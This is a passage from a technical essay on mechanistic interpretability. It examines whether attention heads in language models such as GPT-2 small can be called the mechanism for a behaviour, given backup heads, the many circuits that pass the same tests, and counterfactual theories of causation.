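Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this intuition to what people want from explanations. Researchers see only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after further training. Suppose we explain a child's success at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by saying that the child compares the two relations. The same procedure should then work for arrows pointing up and down, once the child can tell them apart. If the child still fails with arrows, the explanation was too general. An alignment is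 a better guide to new cases when it picks out parts the system itself uses to handle new inputs.

Part of their reply relies on the claim that reversible neural networks could not learn the maps in the theorem. The experiments support this only for the algorithm that stores the first object, whose IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. For the algorithms based on equality and for the indirect-object task, reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps.

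Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the reply better. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, IIA was low. The map had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the failure. Test pairs for a claim about a head should therefore differ from the training pairs in ways the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as the names or the sentence template.

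Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and co-authors, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers should do so whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The study does not establish which maps researchers should allow in general, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks.

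### Statistical guarantees

An IIA score is an estimate from a sample of input pairs, and researchers often report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an average over two distributions that the researcher must state, one of inputs and one of interventions. If a researcher decides on n tests in advance, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

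of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. A version that adapts to the scores' variability needs far fewer tests when most scores agree. It also lets researchers test likely failures more often, as long as they weight the results to match the original distribution.

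Choosing the best of many components requires a further correction, such as dividing δ by the number of candidates. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this widens the margin after 1,000 tests per head from 4.3 to about 6.6 percentage points.

The choice of interventions can affect an IIA score more than sampling error does. Asiaee reduced one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 neurons to the 256 whose activity varied most, and tested whether the small and full networks responded alike to swaps. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed on 99.0% of tests. At 50%, they agreed on 68.9%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different rates of swapping, so an IIA score means little without a description of the swaps.

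Asiaee also applied the method to ordinary patching in the indirect-object task. Restoring three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small recovered an average of 96.4% of the lead that a corrupted prompt had removed, and restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The adaptive method needed only 110 tests to establish that the three heads recover at least 90%. This makes the measurement reliable, but the restored outputs still depend on what earlier heads computed.

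Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from establishing that the proposed abstraction is right, and offers guarantees only for the estimate. In the invented networks with a dispensable component, swapping A alone scores 50% in both network 1 and network 3. More tests would make that estimate more precise, but only a different intervention, holding B fixed, distinguishes the two networks.

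## Evidence from small test networks and from comparing models

Researchers don't know in advance which algorithm a component of a large language model might belong to. If they instead train a small network on artificial data, they know what it has to compute and can check whether each part of the computation has its own head. They can also compare different models, or one model at different stages of training, to see whether the same head performs a given function each time.

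### Independent computations in shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) takes the first approach, with transformers trained on factored sequence processes. In a simple example, two machines, called factors, run side by side. Each has a few hidden states, changes state at random, and at every step emits a symbol that gives a clue to its current state. A token is a pair of symbols, one from each machine. Because the machines are independent, clues about one reveal nothing about the other. To predict the next token well, the network has to estimate both hidden states and update each estimate separately.

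*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers trained on data generated by several factors keep the estimate for each factor in its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that a transformer need not use a separate head to update each estimate.

The reason is that the heads in a layer add their outputs together. Let Aₕ(k) be the attention that head h pays to the token k steps back, and cₕᵢ the strength with which it writes what it finds into the directions for factor i. In the simplest case, the total influence of that token on the estimate for factor i is

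Eᵢ(k) = Σₕ cₕᵢ Aₕ(k).

Accurate prediction requires a particular total for each factor, but it doesn't determine how the heads divide that total. Suppose older tokens lose influence at different rates for the two factors, and the network has two heads:

| | One token back | Two tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| Influence needed for factor 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Influence needed for factor 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
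| Attention of head A | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention of head B | 0.60 | 0.39 |

Neither head's attention is right for either factor, but combinations of the two are. 2B − A gives 0.70 and 0.49, the correct values for factor 1, and 3A − 2B gives 0.30 and 0.09, the correct values for factor 2. Two heads that each handled one factor would produce the same predictions.

The researchers' measure for such cases, effective subspace attention, combines where the heads attend with what they write into a factor's directions. The sum E, a simplified version of this measure, is the same for the shared heads and the specialized ones, so it can reveal an exact computation even when each head's attention looks meaningless.

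In the trained networks, some heads specialized in one factor, some combined with others to handle one factor, and some contributed to several. Which arrangement emerged depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the eigenvalues of the process that generated the data. Here an eigenvalue, λ, is the fraction of a token's influence that remains after each step. In the table, λ is 0.7 for factor 1 and 0.3 for factor 2.

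Simplex, a research group, published predictions of how many heads two independent processes would need:

| Eigenvalues | Predicted heads |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 |

When a process has a negative eigenvalue, the influence of past tokens alternates between positive and negative with distance. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the process needs two heads, one for the even distances and one that writes with the opposite sign for the odd distances. Two processes with eigenvalues 0.7 and −0.7 need influence of the same size at every distance, so they can share both heads. These predictions rest on a view of attention supported by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), who found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that transformers update their estimates by a partial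 form of Bayesian inference that attention can carry out in parallel.

If a network used the shared heads in the first table, removing head A would disrupt both estimates. A researcher might conclude that A performs a general function, when the network performs two separate functions and has no head dedicated to either. The artificial task shows that this can happen, but doesn't show how common it is in models trained on ordinary text.

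Language models may also spread computation across attention heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divided the weight matrices that determine attention in a language model into learned parts. Most parts had non-zero weights in every head of their layer, and none belonged to one head alone. The researchers call this weak evidence of computation across heads, since a part's weights in a head may have little effect.

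A function that several heads perform only in combination supports a distributed account. Two other findings are easy to confuse with it:

- **Different parts, same algorithm.** Head 9.6 might copy the name in one model and head 4.6 in another.
- **Different algorithms, same behaviour.** One model might choose the name that occurs once, while another always chooses the name that comes first, and both would be right on sentences where these coincide.

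Both findings can support multiple realization, though by Polger and Shapiro's standard only different algorithms would clearly qualify. Neither shows that a function is distributed, because each model could still have a single head that performs it.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even for a single network, several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

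Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to assign every neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each circuit had an average of 536 such assignments, or about 45,500 in total across the 85 circuits.

Starting from algorithms instead of circuits did not solve the problem. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had such mappings, so the test did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

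No network had exactly one circuit reading, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700.

Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though not beyond four gates. This offers some hope for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. However, they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

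When the only evidence for a circuit or algorithm is that it passed such a test, these results weaken the case for calling it *the* mechanism. The test supports only the claim that it is *a* circuit able to produce the behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help much, because several can be equally small. Méloux and colleagues also see no reason to reject a quite different explanation merely because it needs one more neuron.

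However, counting the explanations that pass does not show how many mechanisms the network has. Many of the circuits may overlap heavily, and deleting the rest of a network can give the remaining neurons inputs they never normally receive. Measuring what each neuron contributes when the whole network runs normally could rule out some candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, or accepting several explanations if the goal is only to predict and control the network.

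### Two circuits for the indirect-object task

The same problem arises in GPT-2 small. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a search to select connections that can perform the indirect-object task when all others carry zeros. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. This gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every test sentence.

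Across 20 searches, the circuits shared only 11connections. Without the penalty they shared 20 connections, so the penalty alone does not explain the variety. Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not backups, because they are active when the model runs normally. In their view, the task has no single privileged mechanism.

But a circuit that can do a task alone may not do it in the intact model. For example, Chen and colleagues' smallest circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. It has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

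Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. In the small circuit, it receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends to all words equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" more, which leaves "Mary" as the answer. If this is right, the small circuit produces the same behaviour as the intact model by a different algorithm, so it does not show how the model normally does the task.

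Another result casts doubt on the idea of many independent circuits. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If the model had many other complete circuits, they would probably have preserved the answer. However, 31% is worse than guessing between the two names, so the removal may also have pushed the model towards the wrong name.

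Part of the variety comes from a lenient test, which only required a circuit to rank one name above the other. Chen and colleagues also used a different search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the intact model's predictions for all words. The stricter goal made the circuits more alike but still did not produce a unique one.

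### Different circuits that do the same thing

Researchers often interpret a difference between two circuits as a difference in mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this interpretation with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers varied only how often the words occur in the training data, which doesn't change the task.

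Researchers searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran three searches per model on each of four word-frequency ranges and one mixed set, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. Someone who compared only their structure might conclude that the models copy rare words in a special way.

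Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other sets of words. Connections found only for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections found for most of the ranges alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal states between common and rare words using interchange interventions, which supported the same conclusion. Repeated searches within a single frequency range also gave different circuits, so the search itself caused much of the variation.

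Such a negative result would mean little if the tests could not detect real differences. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and give a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two tasks relied on different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed small differences between common and rare words, or differences inside a single component.

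The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. A circuit containing the right heads may therefore pass the test even if the search hasn't identified which of their connections matter.

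Searches for heads show a similar pattern. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse words from the prompt. Searches on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but these repeatedly included a shared component that also worked for other kinds of relation. Finding a head in one search but not another is therefore weak evidence of a special mechanism. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

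In 2025, Mahaut and Franzon found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through qualitatively different internal computations. Because the algorithms themselves seem to differ, this is better evidence for multiple realization than a list of circuits with different connections.

### Heads that change during training

In an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that heads can exchange roles while the algorithm stays the same. They examined Pythia models at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which had continued series such as days of the week, lost this role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 became better at it. The model's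 performance remained stable.

Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the indirect-object circuit to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. The first step runs from the heads that detect the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads, the second from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and the third from the name movers and copy-suppression heads to the answer. For each step, they used path patching to compare the effect of the heads at the start of the step with the effect of all the heads that could have influenced it. Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect on the answer, and the figures for the other two steps were generally above 50%. None of the figures changed dramatically when individual heads gained or lost their roles.

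The results were also similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with some differences. The smallest, for example, did not use duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right one. A head can therefore keep the same general role while having the opposite effect on a particular task.

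This is evidence that different parts can carry out the same algorithm, but not that the intact model had backup parts, because training changed the weights between measurements. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable during these changes, but they did not test this. Their evidence for a stable algorithm is limited to one simple task and one family of models, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

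In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained copies of 26 kinds of GPT-like model, starting each copy from different random weights. They trained 50 copies of each smaller kind and 5 of each kind the size of GPT-2 small. They gave the copies the same prompts and matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention was most similar. A similarity score of 1 means that the two attention patterns have the same shape.

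In one eight-layer model, the average stability score was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were also the least stable in other models, and the drop was larger in models with more layers. Letting a head match one from any layer raised the scores only slightly. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than the stable heads in the same layer, so the instability is not limited to unimportant heads.

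The residual stream was much more consistent between copies than the heads were. This would be expected if different heads can produce similar totals, as in the factored task, but the comparison does not prove that they can. Two heads can attend to different words and still have the same role, or attend to the same words and copy different information. Bali and colleagues' scores therefore show that a head found in one model may have no close match in another copy, but they do not show whether the copies use different algorithms.

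How consistently a function ends up in the same head across copies of a model also depends partly on the training method. Using AdamW, a common method that keeps weights from growing too large, made the copies' heads considerably more similar.

### Facts and context in larger models

Claims about specialized heads may also fail in larger or newer models. In 2024, Ortu and co-authors studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where a model can repeat "Google" or give the true answer, "Apple". They reported that a few heads largely determine which answer the model gives.

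Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed this for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2 small, the important heads included 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers from the indirect-object task. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

The same approach was much less effective in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model about the same size as Pythia 6.9B. Only one head clearly favoured the false answer, while many heads contributed to the true one. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

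This could mean that Llama spreads the function over more heads, but Dotsinski and colleagues note that their method may have missed the specialized ones. They ranked heads with the logit lens, which can be unreliable in larger models. About half of the final scores for the two answers also appeared only in the last layer, and they could not explain why.

Even in GPT-2 small, the two heads' influence depended on the prompts. Strengthening them made most answers true only for topics such as cars and computers, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time without any change to its heads.

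The Llama result could be consistent with the finding by Campregher et al. that heads in larger models are more specialized by subject matter. If one head matters for cars and another for films, each may have a large effect on its own subject and a small effect on average. Researchers could test this in Llama by choosing and changing heads separately for each subject. Large effects would show that the function belongs to different heads on different inputs. If no small group of heads had a large effect on any subject, even with suspected backups held fixed, the distributed account would be more likely.

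## Which localization claims survive backup components

An ablation compares what a network did with what it would have done without some component. Philosophers who define causes by such comparisons have long known that the comparisons can mislead when a second cause is available. Their standard example has the same structure as a head with a backup.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both aim accurately. If the rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough to break the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can, her throw preempts his. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but in the second it is clear that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

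David Lewis set out the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in *Causation* (1973). An event E depends on an event C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. C causes E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E.

A chain of dependence accounts for some cases of preemption. Suppose Billy throws only if Suzy does not. Once Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy isn't going to throw, so the breaking depends on the rock's flight and the flight depends on Suzy's throw. But if both have thrown, Billy's rock is on its way the whole time. The breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point before the impact, so there is no chain.

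A name mover with a backup in a later layer is like the case in which Billy waits. Once the backup has run and contributed little, the answer depends on the vector the name mover wrote to the residual stream, and that vector depends on the name mover. Under Lewis's 1973 theory, the name mover can therefore be a cause even though ablating it changes little.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to illustrate a separate problem with chains of dependence. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

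Lewis later conceded, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails when causes are redundant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led him to revise his theory fairly radically. In the revised version, a cause influences whether, when or how the effect happens. If Suzy had thrown a slightly heavier rock, the bottle would have broken a little differently, while a heavier rock from Billy would have changed nothing.

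This suits neural networks, whose outputs vary by degrees. But a component can influence how far an answer scores above the alternatives without determining which answer scores highest. A component that lowers the answer's score also has influence.

### Backup heads as cases of preemption

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers rely on counterfactual theories without allowing for the theories' known weaknesses. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, in which the primary component's activity triggers something that cancels the backup's effect.

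McDougall and colleagues found evidence for such a trigger in the weights of GPT-2 small by calculating how a name mover's output changes where later heads attend. When a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend less to that name and the negative name movers attend more to it. The name movers therefore partly cause the backups' low activity, as preemption requires. McDougall and colleagues do not know exactly which part of the name movers' output is responsible. Removing the direction that represents the predicted name had little effect on most backups, so they must respond to something else in that output.

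Mueller's claim that ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss the backup is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup restores the behaviour completely, ablating either component alone changes nothing, and the researcher misses both.

Overdetermination is harder to find, because no component's activity changes in a way that would reveal it. Mueller describes two neurons that both excite a third. Either can bring the third close to its maximum, so removing one makes little difference. But Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured.

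Later work has found partial redundancy among components that act at the same time. In the models with two truth-verdict neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that disturbing both at low doses changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. They infer that when they disturbed only one neuron, the other still supplied part of the signal.

Among the indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small, the known backups contribute a little alongside the name movers on ordinary runs, and more after the name movers are removed. The alternative circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found can each do the task alone, but may not do it in the intact model. None of these results shows two components of a large language model that both act on an ordinary run and would each suffice alone.

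### The modified definition of an actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, as opposed to what generally causes such events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Let X be a variable, or several variables together, with the actual value x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

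1. X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
2. There is some set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that if W stays at its actual values and X changes to some other value, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is an ordinary ablation test, except that the researcher may hold other variables fixed. Earlier versions of the definition also let the researcher set W to values it did not actually have, for example by supposing that Billy never threw. The modified version allows only actual values.

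In the preemption case, Billy's rock did not hit an intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever Billy does, even if we hold other facts fixed. The analysis needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, because a model with only the two throws and the broken bottle cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination.

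In Halpern's example of overdetermination, lightning strikes a forest and someone drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Under the modified definition, neither is a cause by itself, because without one the other would still have started the fire. Together they are a cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

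Whether a component counts as a cause also depends on the threshold that defines the outcome. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the first is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. In the same way, a head may be a cause of "Mary" leading by at least 3 logits without being a cause of the model's preferring "Mary".

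Halpern does not claim to have proved that this is the right definition, only that it gives sensible answers in many difficult cases.

### Holding the backup at its actual value

To apply the definition to a head, a researcher can save every component's output on a prompt, remove the head, hold some of the later components at their saved outputs, and check whether the behaviour fails. The freezing test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this for the three name movers together, with the eight known backups held fixed. Other choices of what to hold give very different results:

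| Components held fixed | Lead without the name movers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| The eight known backups | 1.72 | 0.85 |
| Every other component | about 0.05 | 2.52 |

The intact lead is 2.57. The last row is not a separate experiment but follows from the name movers' combined direct effect.

With only the known backups held fixed, the model still prefers "Mary" on average, so this choice of W does not show that the name movers caused the preference. Holding everything else fixed nearly eliminates the lead. But these are averages, and the definition applies to single events. The name movers may have determined the answer on some sentences and only increased the lead on others. A researcher would have to run the test sentence by sentence to find out.

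Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, turned Halpern's idea into a score. They use the term "witnesses" for the later components that they hold fixed. Let M be the components under test, Y the lead of the right answer, a the original prompt and a′ an altered one. The score is

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a)),

which is the lead lost when M takes its values from the altered prompt while the witnesses W keep their values from the original. Since researchers rarely know which components to hold, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the score over many choices of M and W.

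In the indirect-object task, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14 without witnesses, so the backups looked more important. With witnesses, the backups scored 0.60 and the name movers 1.16. These scores average a component's importance over many possible arrangements. Halpern asks whether the outcome depends on the component in any arrangement, so a component could be an actual cause and still have a low average.

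Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built a method that searches for circuits by scoring sets of heads, and tested it on five tasks in three models. It was only slightly better than patching heads one at a time at finding heads whose removal harms a task, averaging 0.65 against 0.64 with one setting per model. A score of 1 means that removing even a very small set does as much damage as patching every head. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed lowered the scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the selected heads more specific to the task but reduced the damage from removing them. Witnesses therefore seem more useful for working out what a known head did on a run than for finding important heads.

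### The objection about states the network never enters

When researchers remove the name movers and hold the backups at their saved outputs, they create a state that the network would not produce, because the backups would have copied the name once the name movers were gone. It may seem wrong to base a claim about the network's normal operation on such a state.

Halpern discusses a case in which an engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin before the train arrives. Suppose the model has a variable for whether the train took the left-hand track. If that variable is held at its actual value, "no", and the engineer does not flip the switch, the train takes neither track and never arrives. Under the definition, flipping the switch is therefore a cause of the arrival, although it only changed the route.

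Halpern's remedy, from work with Christopher Hitchcock, is to disregard states that are less normal than the actual one. A train that disappears at a switch is less normal than one that takes the right-hand track. But the same rule might prevent researchers from recognising any preemption in GPT-2 small, because a backup that stays inactive after the name movers are gone is also abnormal for that model.

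For components that write directly to the output, such as the name movers, a better reply is that researchers can measure their direct effect in a run without interventions. The last row of the table therefore doesn't depend on evidence from a model in an abnormal state. This reply doesn't cover heads that work through later components, such as the S-inhibition heads.

For those heads, researchers can at least limit how unusual the state is. Each component they hold fixed keeps a value it took on the same prompt, unlike in zero ablation. They can hold only the suspected backups fixed, let the rest of the network respond, and check that the result holds for other choices of W.

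In the train example, the left-hand track must be available if the question is whether the train would have arrived without the engineer. A claim that a name mover did the copying on a certain run is more like a claim about which track the train used, and the availability of another track is irrelevant to that.

### Why Shapley values cannot settle the matter

Another way to avoid choosing what to hold fixed is to remove every possible combination of components and average the results. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by adding the components one at a time in every possible order and averaging each component's contribution when it is added. *Conditional Co-Ablation* mentions Neuron Shapley, an existing method that applies this idea to neural networks.

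Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and either is enough for the right answer. Score the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With neither component the score is 0, and with A, B or both it is 1. If A joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 1. If it joins second, the score is already 1 and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore

(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5,

and B's is the same.

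The Shapley values are the same whether both components act on an ordinary run or B acts only when A is removed, because the four scores are identical in the two cases. B receives half of the total even if it does nothing on an ordinary run. More test prompts would not distinguish the two cases, nor would any other formula that uses only the final scores after different removals.

The researcher has to check whether B was active while A was present. If it was, removing A while holding B at the same value leaves the answer right, so neither component is a cause on its own. If B was inactive, removing A while holding B inactive makes the answer wrong, so A was the cause. The invented networks in the discussion of interchange interventions also differ in this way, although ablating A gives the same result in each.

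Single ablations would give both A and B a score of 0. Shapley values are better here because they show that both components can matter, but they don't show which one produced the answer.

### Counterweights need separate treatment

Holding components fixed works well for backups but can give the wrong answer for counterweights, which oppose a component instead of replacing it. Suppose the rest of a network gives "Mary" a lead of 1 logit. Component P adds 2, and a later component N responds to P by subtracting 2, so the lead is still 1. If a researcher removes P and lets N respond, N subtracts nothing and the lead remains 1, so P makes no difference to the lead.

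But if the researcher removes P and holds N at −2, the lead becomes −1 and the model chooses the wrong name. The modified definition then counts P as a cause of the right answer, even though P only offset the negative contribution that it caused N to make.

Halpern considers a case with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and the person survives. The person would die if the poison were in the coffee without the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern again rules out this verdict by appealing to normality, since an assassin who adds poison without the antidote contradicts the story.

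In neural networks, a more practical way to tell a counterweight from a backup is to check whether the later component opposes the answer before anyone intervenes, since only a counterweight does. To estimate what the primary component adds, researchers should hold the backups fixed and let the counterweights respond to the intervention.

This makes the second row of the table the most useful one for the name movers. It excludes the extra copying by the known backups but includes the weaker opposition from the negative name movers. By this estimate, the name movers contribute about 0.85 logits, a third of the 2.57-logit lead. The figure is probably too low, because heads not listed as backups may also copy the name more after the removal. The direct effect of 2.52 overestimates the net contribution, because it leaves out the opposition that the name movers trigger in the negative name movers.

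To measure self-repair in this task, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and compared every later head's direct effect before and after. The two negative name movers, which oppose "Mary" in the intact model, accounted for 39% of the total recovery. Most of the rest came from heads that had not strongly opposed "Mary" in the intact model, so reduced opposition cannot explain their response.

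### The five readings

Backups affect each reading of "this head is the mechanism" differently.

**The head contributes to the behaviour.** When the head is removed, a backup can hide any contribution the head made in the original run. Testing this claim therefore requires holding the backups fixed while letting the counterweights respond. If the lead falls, the head contributes. If a counterweight cancels the head's effect completely, as N does to P, the head has a direct effect but makes no net contribution to that behaviour.

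**The head fills a role.** This claim survives the discovery of a backup, just as a kidney has a function even though people have two. The stronger claim that only this head has the role does not survive. The more serious risk is that researchers have described the role wrongly because they tested too few inputs. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a third neuron predict country names. The first two could look like duplicates on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would distinguish them. A claim about a head's role therefore needs evidence from many kinds of input, especially inputs for which rival descriptions of the role predict different outputs.

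**The head produces the behaviour in the undisturbed network.** This claim survives preemption, because a backup that would act only if the head failed contributes nothing while the head is intact. It fails for a single head under overdetermination, where two heads both act and either would be enough. The claim then has to cover the pair, with each head only part of the cause. The same is true when several heads each contribute part of the effect, even if none would be enough by itself. Researchers can test the claim by intervening on the head while holding later backups at the values they normally take on each input. They should state the result for a specified outcome, such as choosing the right name or reaching a certain lead.

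**The behaviour cannot occur without the head.** One adequate backup refutes this claim. Testing the network with the backup held fixed cannot support it, because the claim is about what the network can do when its other components are free to respond. Researchers can only make the claim about a larger set that includes the backups. In GPT-2 small, even the set of three name movers and eight known backups is too small, since the model still favours "Mary" by 1.27 logits on average without them.

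A larger set will eventually pass, but the claim becomes less informative as the set grows. Removing all 144 heads, for example, would stop the behaviour. One remedy, based on Halpern's third condition, is to require that no smaller part of the set would pass. The damage should also be specific to the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task of interest. Some of the search methods they tested scored below zero on at least one task, because removing the selected heads harmed other tasks more, on average, than the intended one.

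*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that passed a check for backups. The researchers removed a circuit's connections from each of four models and repeated the search that had found it. Circuits made from the remaining connections recovered almost none of the behaviour, even when the researchers removed only the 20 connections that seemed most necessary. This is evidence against a compact backup of the kind the search can detect. However, if the removed connections include one that every route needs, the search will fail even if other parts of the circuit have replacements.

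**The claim that a head is the whole mechanism** is false for most heads even without backups, because they depend on earlier heads for their input. Researchers can instead make a claim about a set of components and the variables they carry. For example, they could propose that the name movers and their backups jointly carry the name to be output. To test this, they would copy the whole set's activity from one sentence to another and check whether the model outputs the name the hypothesis predicts. Repeating the test with the name movers removed would show whether the backups carry the same variable when they act alone. The set should also pass the completeness test.

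The components that can perform a behaviour alone may differ from those whose removal stops it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this difference when they compared their method with one trained to find circuits that work alone. Their method was generally better at finding heads whose removal does damage, while the other was often better at finding circuits that work alone. A claim about a set of components therefore has to specify whether the set is sufficient for the behaviour, necessary for it, or both.

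### A name mover, the copy-suppression head and a truth-verdict neuron

Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small contributes to the indirect-object task by copying the name it attends to. On ordinary runs, it shares this work with heads 9.6 and 10.0 and, to a smaller extent, with the backups. It is not necessary for the behaviour and is only part of the mechanism, so it can accurately be called one of the heads that copy the name, but not the mechanism for identifying indirect objects.

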